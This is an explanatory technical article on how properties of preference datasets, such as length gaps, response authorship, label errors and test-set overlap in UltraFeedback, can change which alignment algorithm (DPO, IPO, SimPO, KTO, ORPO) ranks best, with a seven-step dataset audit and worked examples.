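# How preference-dataset properties change which alignment algorithm looks best

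## What is compared when two alignment algorithms are ranked

Alignment algorithms train a language model to give the kind of answers people want. Most learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). Researchers have proposed many of these algorithms since 2023. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for widely used training software, lists more than a dozen variants that a user can swap by changing one setting. Researchers who introduce a new variant usually train the same model with it and with several rivals, score the results on a benchmark, and report which scored highest.

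Any ranking of two alignment algorithms is based on a particular dataset of preference pairs. Datasets differ in how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones, whether the responses come from the model being trained or from quite different models, how far apart the two responses are in quality, and how many labels are wrong. Each of these properties could plausibly change which algorithm ranks higher, but papers often don't report them. Their effect depends on what the algorithms compute from a pair.

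### The training pipeline

Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and train it to imitate example responses. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps, in which the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and an annotator marks one as better. The annotator may be a person or another language model.

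Hugging Face's format for preference pairs requires only a prompt ("The sky is"), a chosen response ("blue") and a rejected response ("green"). It doesn't require the name of the model that wrote the text, how much better the chosen response was, or how sure the annotator felt. A dataset can therefore reach the training software without most of this information, even though these factors still affect the result.

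In the textbook sequence, the responses come from the language model being trained (the "policy"), so the data is on-policy. In practice, most people download a public dataset whose responses came from another source, so the data is off-policy. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the starting model to imitate the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

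From the pairs, developers can take either of two routes. The older one trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical quality score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences like this:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

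Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. A score difference of 1 means that annotators prefer the first response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this step, limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works similarly but samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each one against the rest of the group. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* samples 16 per question.

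The newer approach, a direct alignment algorithm, trains the policy on the preference pairs with a single loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize). It uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Popular comparisons of PPO with DPO on the same dataset involve two sources of training text as well as two algorithms. PPO uses the preference pairs only to train the reward model, and the policy then learns from responses it has just generated. Under a direct alignment algorithm such as DPO, the policy learns from the responses in the dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) accordingly classes PPO and GRPO as online methods and DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as offline ones.

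### What each loss takes from a pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from a piece of algebra. The reinforcement-learning objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy. The reward is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the best policy's probability for the response over the reference model's, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. They put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both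 responses, so it cancels. To write the result compactly, let

$$h = \big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

where $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same quantity for the reference model. Each bracket is thus a log-ratio, policy to reference, for one response. The number $h$ measures how much training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, starting from the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

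$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity inside $\sigma$, here $\beta h$, is the implicit margin. A language model assigns a response the product of its token probabilities, so each log-probability in $h$ is a sum over all the tokens of a response.

When the policy starts out identical to the reference model, the margin $h$ is zero for every pair. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $h$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that has reached $h = 20$ still has a weight of 0.12. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps increasing $h$ on pairs it already orders correctly.

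Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected to exactly this. If annotators always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry formula needs an infinite reward difference to match them, and the optimal policy gives the other response a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is. The penalty for drifting stops working. And a dataset can easily look that one-sided when the annotators aren't: if 80% of people prefer a response and only one or two of them label the pair, the data will often show unanimity. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic curve with a square:

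$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant $\tau$, like $\beta$, sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. A pair at $h = 5$ contributes nothing further, and a pair at $h = 20$ pushes the policy back towards 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) interprets the loss as a regression in which the policy's margin on every pair must exceed the reference model's by a constant. That constant is the same whether the preference is slight or strong.

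Two papers that both report results for "IPO" may have used losses that treat response length differently. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists IPO among the methods that sum log-probabilities over tokens. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes averaging them over tokens for IPO and summing them for DPO. Readers can only tell which version a paper used by checking its code.

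Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. Their simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad \bar\ell_\theta(y) = \frac{\ell_\theta(y)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so that each term is an average per token, a change meant to stop the loss from favouring long responses. The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the lead that the loss asks the chosen response to have. It is a training setting and has nothing to do with how much better an annotator thought the response was. Part of the case for the change was an observation about DPO. Among UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by its own implicit reward, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability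 than the rejected one, and average log-probability is roughly what guides the model when it writes.

Removing the reference model also changes where training begins. DPO starts every pair at $h = 0$, regardless of who wrote the responses, whereas SimPO starts each pair at the difference in the starting model's average log-probability for the two responses. That difference depends on how familiar each response is to the model.

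Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. For each response, it computes the same policy-to-reference log-ratio that appears in DPO and compares it with a baseline that estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. Training aims to raise the ratio above the baseline for desirable responses and lower it below the baseline for undesirable ones. Responses whose ratios are already very far from the baseline, in either direction, have almost no effect on training. To run KTO on a preference dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ pairs into $2n$ separate examples and label every rejected response undesirable. They rightly call this assumption naive, since a good answer that lost to an excellent one becomes an example of what to avoid.

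Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to a term that contrasts the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a per-token average probability. *ORPO* (2024) presents the method as a way to merge SFT and preference training into one stage, without a reference model. Because ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, the absolute quality of that response should matter more directly to ORPO than to DPO, which depends only on the contrast between the two responses.

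| Method | What it trains on | Log-probabilities | Reference model | Constant margin in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Summed | Yes | None |
| IPO | Pairs | Summed, but averaged in some software | Yes | $1/(2\tau)$, an exact target |
| SimPO | Pairs | Averaged | No | $\gamma$, a lead to exceed |
| KTO | Single responses | Summed | Yes | None |
| ORPO | Pairs, plus imitation of the chosen response | Averaged | No | None |

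Dataset properties affect a ranking through these columns. If the chosen responses are longer, a summed log-probability and an averaged one will differ. If another model wrote the responses, the reference model may assign them low probability. A pairwise loss, which compares two responses, will treat responses of nearly equal quality differently from a pointwise loss, which evaluates each response separately. None of the five takes the annotator's score as an input.

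### Datasets and benchmarks

Comparisons of alignment algorithms often use the same few datasets. UltraFeedback contains varied prompts with responses from a range of language models, and GPT-4 scored the responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a version with 61,135 training pairs. Anthropic HH-RLHF contains human judgements of which of two assistant replies is more helpful or more harmless. Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with pairs of short summaries that people compared.

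Experiments listed under the same dataset name may use different data. Meng and colleagues ran half of their experiments on the standard UltraFeedback pairs. For the other half, they kept only the prompts and had the starting model write five new responses to each. They scored these responses with PairRM, a small ranking model, and used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. A summary table could label both halves "UltraFeedback".

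Most of the scores come from three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Papers usually report the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder technical questions. It uses the same judge, but compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 and doesn't adjust for length. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems whose final answers a program can check.

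The choice of benchmark can change which algorithm ranks higher even when the preference data stay the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and scored it on GSM8K, where KTO reached 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. Meng and colleagues trained a very similar model on the same dataset and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% and KTO 13.1%. The two groups also tuned their methods differently. Because both used UltraFeedback, their disagreement is not evidence that the dataset affects the ranking.

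### Ranking reversals

A ranking reversal occurs when method A beats method B on one dataset and loses to it on another. The scores below are invented.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 24 |
| Method B | 26 | 28 |

Method A leads method B by four points on dataset 1 and trails it by four on dataset 2. The ranking reverses because the difference between the methods changes sign. Whether either method's own score rises or falls between datasets doesn't matter here, since one dataset may be better for every method. If A's lead had only shrunk from four points to one, the data would still have affected the comparison, but the advice to a practitioner would be the same.

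Suppose a paper contains only the first column. "A beats B" is true of the runs it reports, but the properties of dataset 1 are an unstated condition on that result. Repeating the training or enlarging the benchmark would make the 30 and the 26 more precise without revealing anything about the second column. DPO's history suggests that the condition can matter a good deal. The method came out in May 2023 and its loss stayed the same, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, it took until about that autumn for people to find the data and settings that made it work.

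Comparing results across papers is worse. Suppose one paper reports a score of 30 for method A on dataset 1, and another reports 28 for method B on dataset 2. A reader would conclude that A is better by two points. If the papers had swapped datasets, they would have reported 24 for A and 26 for B, and the reader would have concluded that B is better by two points. The dataset is a confounder here because it varies along with the algorithm and could account for the whole difference. The starting model and the amount of tuning usually vary as well.

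### Grades of evidence

The best evidence that a dataset property changes a ranking is an isolating experiment, which changes only that property and holds the model, the tuning effort and the evaluation fixed. It has to test two algorithms on each of two versions of the data. Many careful studies vary only the data or only the algorithm. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss throughout and varies only how its pairs are built. This cleanly tests how data affect DPO, but it cannot show a reversal in ranking because it uses only one loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead vary the loss and hold the data fixed within each of their setups.

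Reversals in which several things changed at once are much more common. Meng and colleagues report one but don't comment on it. With a Mistral 7B model that they had fine-tuned themselves and the standard UltraFeedback pairs, DPO scored 10.4 on Arena-Hard and ORPO scored 7.0. With the publicly released Mistral 7B Instruct model and newly written pairs, DPO scored 16.3 and ORPO scored 20.8. The starting model, the source of the responses and the labeller all changed between these runs, and any of the three could have caused the reversal.

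The reversal is also fragile. It does not appear in the same models' length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO stayed ahead both times, or on Arena-Hard when the comparison was repeated with Llama 3. Treating the 500 Arena-Hard questions as independent wins and losses puts each of the two gaps at slightly under two standard errors. This is enough to justify running the isolating experiment, but it is weak evidence for choosing an algorithm.

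Some reversals have been predicted but not observed. Raheja and Pochhi present a theorem about coverage, which is how much of the space of possible responses a dataset includes. To be guaranteed to reach the best policy, offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses any policy might produce, while online methods such as PPO need data that cover only the responses the best policy would produce. PPO could therefore overtake DPO as a dataset gets narrower. But the theorem concerns guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still do well. The theorem also doesn't establish how narrow a dataset of 60,000 pairs must be before the ranking reverses, or whether any dataset in common use is that narrow.

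Small simulations belong with theory for the same reason. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) trained policies that chose among only three responses. DPO made the best response either the most likely or the least likely of the three, depending on how often each pair appeared in the data, a property that few papers report. A real language model chooses among vastly more responses, and what it learns from one prompt also changes its responses to others, so the effect at full scale could be much smaller, or larger.

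## Measuring the dataset before training

Auditing a preference dataset takes far less compute than training on it. Most checks are simple counts, and the slowest need only one pass of an existing model over the data. Before training, someone comparing DPO with SimPO can find out whether the chosen responses are mostly longer than the rejected ones, mostly written by one strong model, or mostly unlike anything the policy would write. Readers of a published comparison can often run the same checks, because the popular datasets are public.

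### The audit in seven steps

Cleaning comes first because removing pairs changes every later statistic, and the steps that need a GPU come last. The warning values are rules of thumb, so a dataset that exceeds a warning value can still be usable, as long as you report this with the comparison.

1. Look for duplicates and test questions. Put every prompt in lower case, strip the extra spaces and count exact repeats. Then search the prompts for questions from each benchmark. The usual method flags any run of 13 consecutive words that appears in both places. It can't catch a question shorter than 13 words, so short questions need an exact match as well. Repeated prompts with different responses do little harm. A benchmark question in the training data is always a problem, and so is a pair that appears twice with opposite labels.

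2. Measure length. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model to be trained, and record the mean and median length gap and the share of pairs whose chosen response is longer. That share is also the score of a judge who always picks the longer answer, so at 70% a model could get most labels right by learning nothing but length. A share outside 40–60% is worrying, as is a median gap above a fifth of the average response. The average matters because datasets differ so much: Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, give 305 tokens for their own responses and 37 for OpenAI's summaries. A gap of 30 tokens is minor in one and enormous in the other.

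3. Tabulate the authors. Count how often each model appears on the chosen side and on the rejected side. The worrying patterns are a model that appears almost only on one side, and a dataset with nothing from the policy itself. Cui and colleagues drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, and deliberately included several sizes of the same family so that style wouldn't give away quality. The GPT models still scored highest on every aspect. If the dataset has no author column, record that as a gap.

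4. Compute the edit distance within each pair. This is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one response into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing shared). More than a tenth of pairs below 0.2 is a lot. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measure similarity of meaning instead, by turning each response into a vector and taking the cosine between the two. They treat pairs below 0.8 as highly informative. The measures complement each other, since two paraphrases can share few words and still mean the same.

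5. Plot the score margins. Look for ties, negative values and missing scores. *MAPES* (2026) describes a clean-up of UltraFeedback that kept only pairs with complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen response and at most 6,000 tokens. That left 43,080 pairs of a dataset that usually has about 61,000. In one in eight of those, the chosen response didn't score higher on any of the four aspects rated.

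6. Run the reference model over every response, and record the summed log-probability and the average per token. For a baseline, have the same model answer a few hundred of the prompts and score those answers too. Suppose its own answers average −0.5 per token and the dataset's responses average −1.3. A typical token then has a probability of 0.61 in the model's own writing and 0.27 in the dataset, which is a severe source-model mismatch. A difference between the chosen and rejected averages matters too, because SimPO starts from it and DPO doesn't.

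7. Score both responses with an independent reward model, and count how often it prefers the chosen one. This number is easy to misread. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the reward model independently errs on a fraction $f$ of pairs, then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)(1-f) + ef$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of a dataset's labels, the labels could be perfect and the model wrong on a quarter of pairs, or each could equally be wrong on about 15%. The best reward model that Cui and colleagues trained matched human choices in 71% of pairs, averaged over four datasets, so 75% agreement is ordinary. Agreement near 50%, or much lower agreement on a single type of prompt, is a reason to read the disputed pairs by hand.

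### Ten invented pairs

Suppose someone plans to train a small model on the ten pairs below. "Strong" is a large commercial model and "own" is the small model itself. The prompts are all different, and none comes from a benchmark.

| Pair | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Length gap | Author, chosen / rejected | Edit distance | Score margin | Log-probability per token, chosen / rejected | Reward model agrees |
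|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 / 180 | +140 | strong / own | 0.88 | 2 | −1.2 / −0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 410 / 250 | +160 | strong / own | 0.91 | 3 | −1.3 / −0.6 | yes |
| 3 | 150 / 145 | +5 | own / own | 0.06 | 0 | −0.5 / −0.5 | no |
| 4 | 280 / 200 | +80 | strong / own | 0.85 | 1 | −1.1 / −0.4 | yes |
| 5 | 6 / 390 | −384 | own / strong | 0.99 | 6 | −0.6 / −1.2 | no |
| 6 | 300 / 180 | +120 | strong / own | 0.87 | 2 | −1.2 / −0.5 | yes |
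| 7 | 350 / 260 | +90 | strong / own | 0.90 | 1 | −1.4 / −0.6 | yes |
| 8 | 220 / 160 | +60 | strong / own | 0.82 | 1 | −1.0 / −0.5 | no |
| 9 | 190 / 200 | −10 | own / own | 0.12 | 0 | −0.5 / −0.4 | yes |
| 10 | 330 / 220 | +110 | strong / own | 0.86 | 2 | −1.2 / −0.6 | yes |

The chosen response is longer in eight of the ten pairs, and the median length gap is +85 tokens. The mean gap is only +37 because the chosen response in pair 5 is a six-token non-answer that got a top score by mistake. Pair 5 also has the widest score margin, so keeping only wide-margin pairs in the hope of cleaner labels would retain it.

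The reward model's scores don't match three of the labels, a disagreement rate of 30%, but only the label on pair 5 is definitely wrong. Pair 3 consists of two nearly identical texts with tied scores, so its label is close to random. In pair 8, the chosen response is more helpful and the rejected one more cautious, and sensible people could prefer either.

Under the reference model, the chosen responses have an average log-probability of −1.00 per token, and the rejected ones −0.58. The chosen response has the lower average in eight of the ten pairs, so SimPO would start training by scoring the rejected response higher in those eight, while DPO would start with a reward margin of zero in all ten. In seven of the eight, the chosen response is also longer and comes from the strong model. If DPO then beat SimPO on this data, nobody could tell whether length or authorship was responsible.

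### Two faults in UltraFeedback

Real datasets contain pairs like pair 5. GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response an overall score, a written critique, and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the chosen responses by overall score and found that many with a 10, the top mark, had scathing critiques. The bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), explains that the lowest scores, 1 or less, had turned into high ones. A colleague ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques and flagged about 1,800 responses with a 10 and a negative critique. The classifier also made mistakes, such as rating one critique 99% positive when the complaint was that the model had produced no output.

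The standard version of the dataset made the bug worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this version uses the highest-scoring of four responses as the chosen one and a random draw from the other three as the rejected one. A response with a false 10 therefore tended to become the chosen one. Argilla put the total at about 2,000 cases, or roughly 3% of prompts.

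Algorithms would react to these pairs differently. ORPO would train the model to imitate the non-answers. DPO would make large updates toward these labels for as long as the policy ordered the pairs the other way, whereas KTO could give almost no weight to many of them because their log-ratios were far from its baseline. If KTO won such a comparison, readers might conclude that it learns preferences better when it was only less affected by a scoring bug. Nobody appears to have run this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

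Argilla tested the data under DPO after rebuilding the pairs from the average of the four ratings. This changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs. Since the bug affected only about 3% of prompts, most of the change must have come from switching between two reasonable ways of scoring. Argilla then trained a model, Notus, with the same recipe as Hugging Face's Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference within sampling error for 805 questions. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Notus 7.30. A very large change in the labels can therefore leave headline scores almost the same.

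The other fault is overlap with a test set. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and Cui and colleagues included all of it in the dataset to teach truthfulness. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024) counts 817 questions and 3,268 responses in that part of the dataset. Cui and colleagues searched for overlap with three other test sets, removed 48 examples, and advised users to check the rest. Not all users did, and Argilla trained Notus without knowing about the TruthfulQA overlap. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, natolambert warned that the overlap had probably inflated the scores of Zephyr and other models.

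This overlap favours whichever method pulls the policy hardest towards the chosen text. ORPO does that by imitating the text, and other methods do it when their settings allow a large drift from the reference model. The resulting gain on TruthfulQA looks like greater honesty. In an average over six benchmarks, a six-point gain on TruthfulQA alone raises the average by one point, which can be enough to decide a close ranking. The labels also affect the score. Notus and Zephyr were both trained on the test questions, but Notus scored three points lower on them, its largest deficit against Zephyr on any of the seven academic benchmarks that Argilla reports.

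Corrected versions exist. Argilla's collection *preference datasets for dpo* lists one with the averaged ratings and another that also drops the TruthfulQA prompts.

### Five datasets under one algorithm

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs) and then trained on each. TuluDPO is a large general mixture that includes UltraFeedback pairs. ORPO, another mixture, is named after the algorithm but also works with DPO. HelpSteer2 has human ratings, and in Code-Preference-Pairs the rejected program is the chosen one with bugs inserted.

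In the audit, a language model labeled each prompt by topic, difficulty and clarity, using the Magpie annotation framework. A reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses to each prompt. Its scores agreed with only 70–80% of the preference labels in four of the five datasets. Agreement was higher for code, probably because bugs are easier to spot than differences in helpfulness. The two responses were hardest to tell apart by score in HelpSteer2, where the differences clustered around zero, and 35% of that dataset's prompts were rated average or worse.

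FsfairX isn't fully independent of UltraFeedback, because its training data included that dataset. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with a reward model that wasn't trained on the dataset. The model agreed with 73.0% of the labels, which supports the earlier figure for UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues then trained eight models with DPO, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets, and tested them on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and code. The table gives the overall averages for the two models they studied most closely. The "filtered" columns give results for the same datasets without the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the label.

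| Training data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.09 | – | 56.55 | – |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO mixture | 44,000 | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
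| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

DPO training on TuluDPO raised Llama's average score by almost four points, while training on Code-Preference-Pairs barely raised it. But Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, and lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. TuluDPO was also the best of the five datasets on all six other models. UltraFeedback and the ORPO mixture came next, but their order is uncertain because their scores are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables.

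TuluDPO had two advantages besides its quality. Llama and Qwen were each trained for one pass over the data, so TuluDPO gave them about 25 times as many updates as HelpSteer2. The settings for these two models also came from TuluDPO's developers, and the same settings may not suit the other datasets as well. The filtered columns are better evidence that label order matters, because removing pairs improved all ten averages even though it left less data.

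Djuhera and colleagues also built a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with a clear prompt, more than minimal difficulty and a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They then removed the lowest-scoring chosen responses and duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs. Models trained on these pairs did worse on code and instruction-following than models trained on TuluDPO, until the team added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. The final mixture had 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO. Llama scored 56.04 and Qwen 62.05 when trained on it, each at least two points higher than when trained on TuluDPO.

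That two-point lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers revised the recipe after seeing scores on the same benchmarks they used for the final result. One of the 14 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is also a source for UltraFeedback. UltraMix's largest gain on Llama is on TruthfulQA, but leaving it out only reduces the lead from 2.1 points to 1.7.

The filters interact in ways the paper doesn't fully explain. Filtering by reward order helped each dataset separately, but when it was the only filter on the pooled data, Llama scored 51.74, well below its score with unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering by prompt quality alone gave 53.29. Wide score margins did not substitute for correct order. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only wide-margin pairs lowered both leaderboard averages for both models, while keeping only pairs whose order matched the reward model's scores raised them.

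These results show that data affects how well DPO performs. They don't show a ranking reversal, because Djuhera and colleagues tested only DPO, which they list as a limitation. They also used a length-normalised loss, so a dataset with a large length gap might have scored differently under the standard, summed loss.

### Metrics that need a trained reward model

Shen and colleagues compare datasets by training reward models on them, which takes more compute than an audit but measures properties that counting can't. They used four datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

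One metric is how much a reward model improves with more data. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with size, but on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much the full dataset improves results over a 10–25% sample.

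Another property to measure is tolerance of wrong labels. When chosen and rejected were swapped in 30% of pairs, UltraFeedback models kept 93–95% of their accuracy and HH-RLHF models kept 79–93%. Random swaps below 50% leave most labels correct, so the reward model still orders most pairs correctly, but its predicted probabilities shrink towards 0.5. The accuracy percentages slightly overstate the tolerance, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it drops to 55%, not far above guessing.

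Shen and colleagues found that training on dissimilar pairs, as judged by the similarity measure from step 4, often helped the smallest model but made little difference at a billion parameters or more. They trained only reward models, so none of the three metrics has been shown to predict which alignment algorithm will perform best.

### What an audit cannot reveal

An audit can't settle whether a disputed label is wrong or reflects a different standard. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored its 500 UltraFeedback pairs with a third model, trained to judge safety, which agreed with only 45.2% of the labels. That is slightly worse than chance, although two general-purpose reward models had agreed with about 74%. The disputed labels are more likely to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with caution than to be wrong, but someone who audited with the safety model alone might throw out half the dataset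 as mislabelled.

An audit also cannot measure what the dataset lacks, such as good responses that no source model wrote, or detect benchmark questions that the starting model saw in pretraining. It finds only the properties someone thought to check. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to find the others by using sparse autoencoders, networks that break text down into a small number of recognisable features, and looking for the features that predict the labels. Across seven datasets, they found preferences that length counts and edit distances would not reveal. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF annotators disfavoured them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Two datasets could therefore give the same results on all seven audit steps and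 still train models towards opposite preferences.

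## Length gaps between chosen and rejected responses

In many preference datasets, the chosen response is usually the longer one. DPO's loss is sensitive to this difference in length, while losses that average over tokens are much less sensitive to it. In an experiment that varied the length gap, DPO roughly tied with length-corrected DPO when the chosen responses were longer, but scored nine points lower when they were shorter. Length also affects evaluation, because the language models that judge popular benchmarks tend to favour longer answers.

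### How length enters DPO's margin

DPO's margin $h$ is the difference between two log-ratios, each of which is a sum over tokens. Let $q_t$ be the log-ratio, policy to reference, for the token at position $t$. Then

$$h = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} q_t(y_w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} q_t(y_l) = T_w\,\bar q_w - T_l\,\bar q_l$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\bar q_w$ and $\bar q_l$ are the average log-ratios per token.

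Suppose that partway through training, a 400-token chosen response has an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token, for a total of 8, and a 200-token rejected response has an average of 0.03, for a total of 6. DPO uses the totals, so its margin is +2 and the policy already counts as ordering the pair correctly. A loss that uses averages has a margin of −0.01, so under that loss the same policy still counts as ordering the pair incorrectly.

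Rearranging the formula separates the part that depends on the length gap:

$$h = \frac{T_w+T_l}{2}\,(\bar q_w-\bar q_l) \;+\; \frac{\bar q_w+\bar q_l}{2}\,(T_w-T_l)$$

In the example, the per-token part is −3 and the length part is +5. If the two responses were the same length, the length part would be zero, and DPO and an averaged loss would rank them in the same order.

The length part also lets DPO lower its loss in a way unrelated to quality. If training raised the log-ratio of every token in the dataset by 0.01, $h$ would rise by 2 on any pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer, and fall by 2 on any pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens shorter. A margin computed from per-token averages would not change in either case. Training can't raise every token's log-ratio equally, but it can make text that resembles the dataset more likely in general, which lowers DPO's loss when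 most chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones.

### Losses that correct for length

The simplest correction is to divide each sum by its number of tokens. Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar q_w - \bar q_l)\big)$$

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits this averaging method to a hyperparameter study by Ahrabian and colleagues. Averaging the log-ratios of a response's tokens gives a value hundreds of times smaller than summing them, so $\beta$ has to be much larger. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses $\beta = 5$. In a 300-token response, each token's log-ratio is then multiplied by 5/300, or about 0.017, compared with 0.1 in standard DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

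Switching to the length-averaged loss without retuning $\beta$ also changes how far the policy can drift from the reference model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its own DPO variant significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It also notes that normalisation effectively reduces $\beta$, so the drop may have little to do with length.

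SimPO also averages, but it removes the reference model, using the policy's log-probabilities instead of log-ratios, and adds a target margin. *SteadyThought* (2026) presents SimPO as a remedy for DPO's sensitivity to length, but because of these other changes, comparing SimPO with DPO cannot isolate the effect of averaging. Comparing LN-DPO with DPO, with $\beta$ tuned for each, comes much closer to isolating it.

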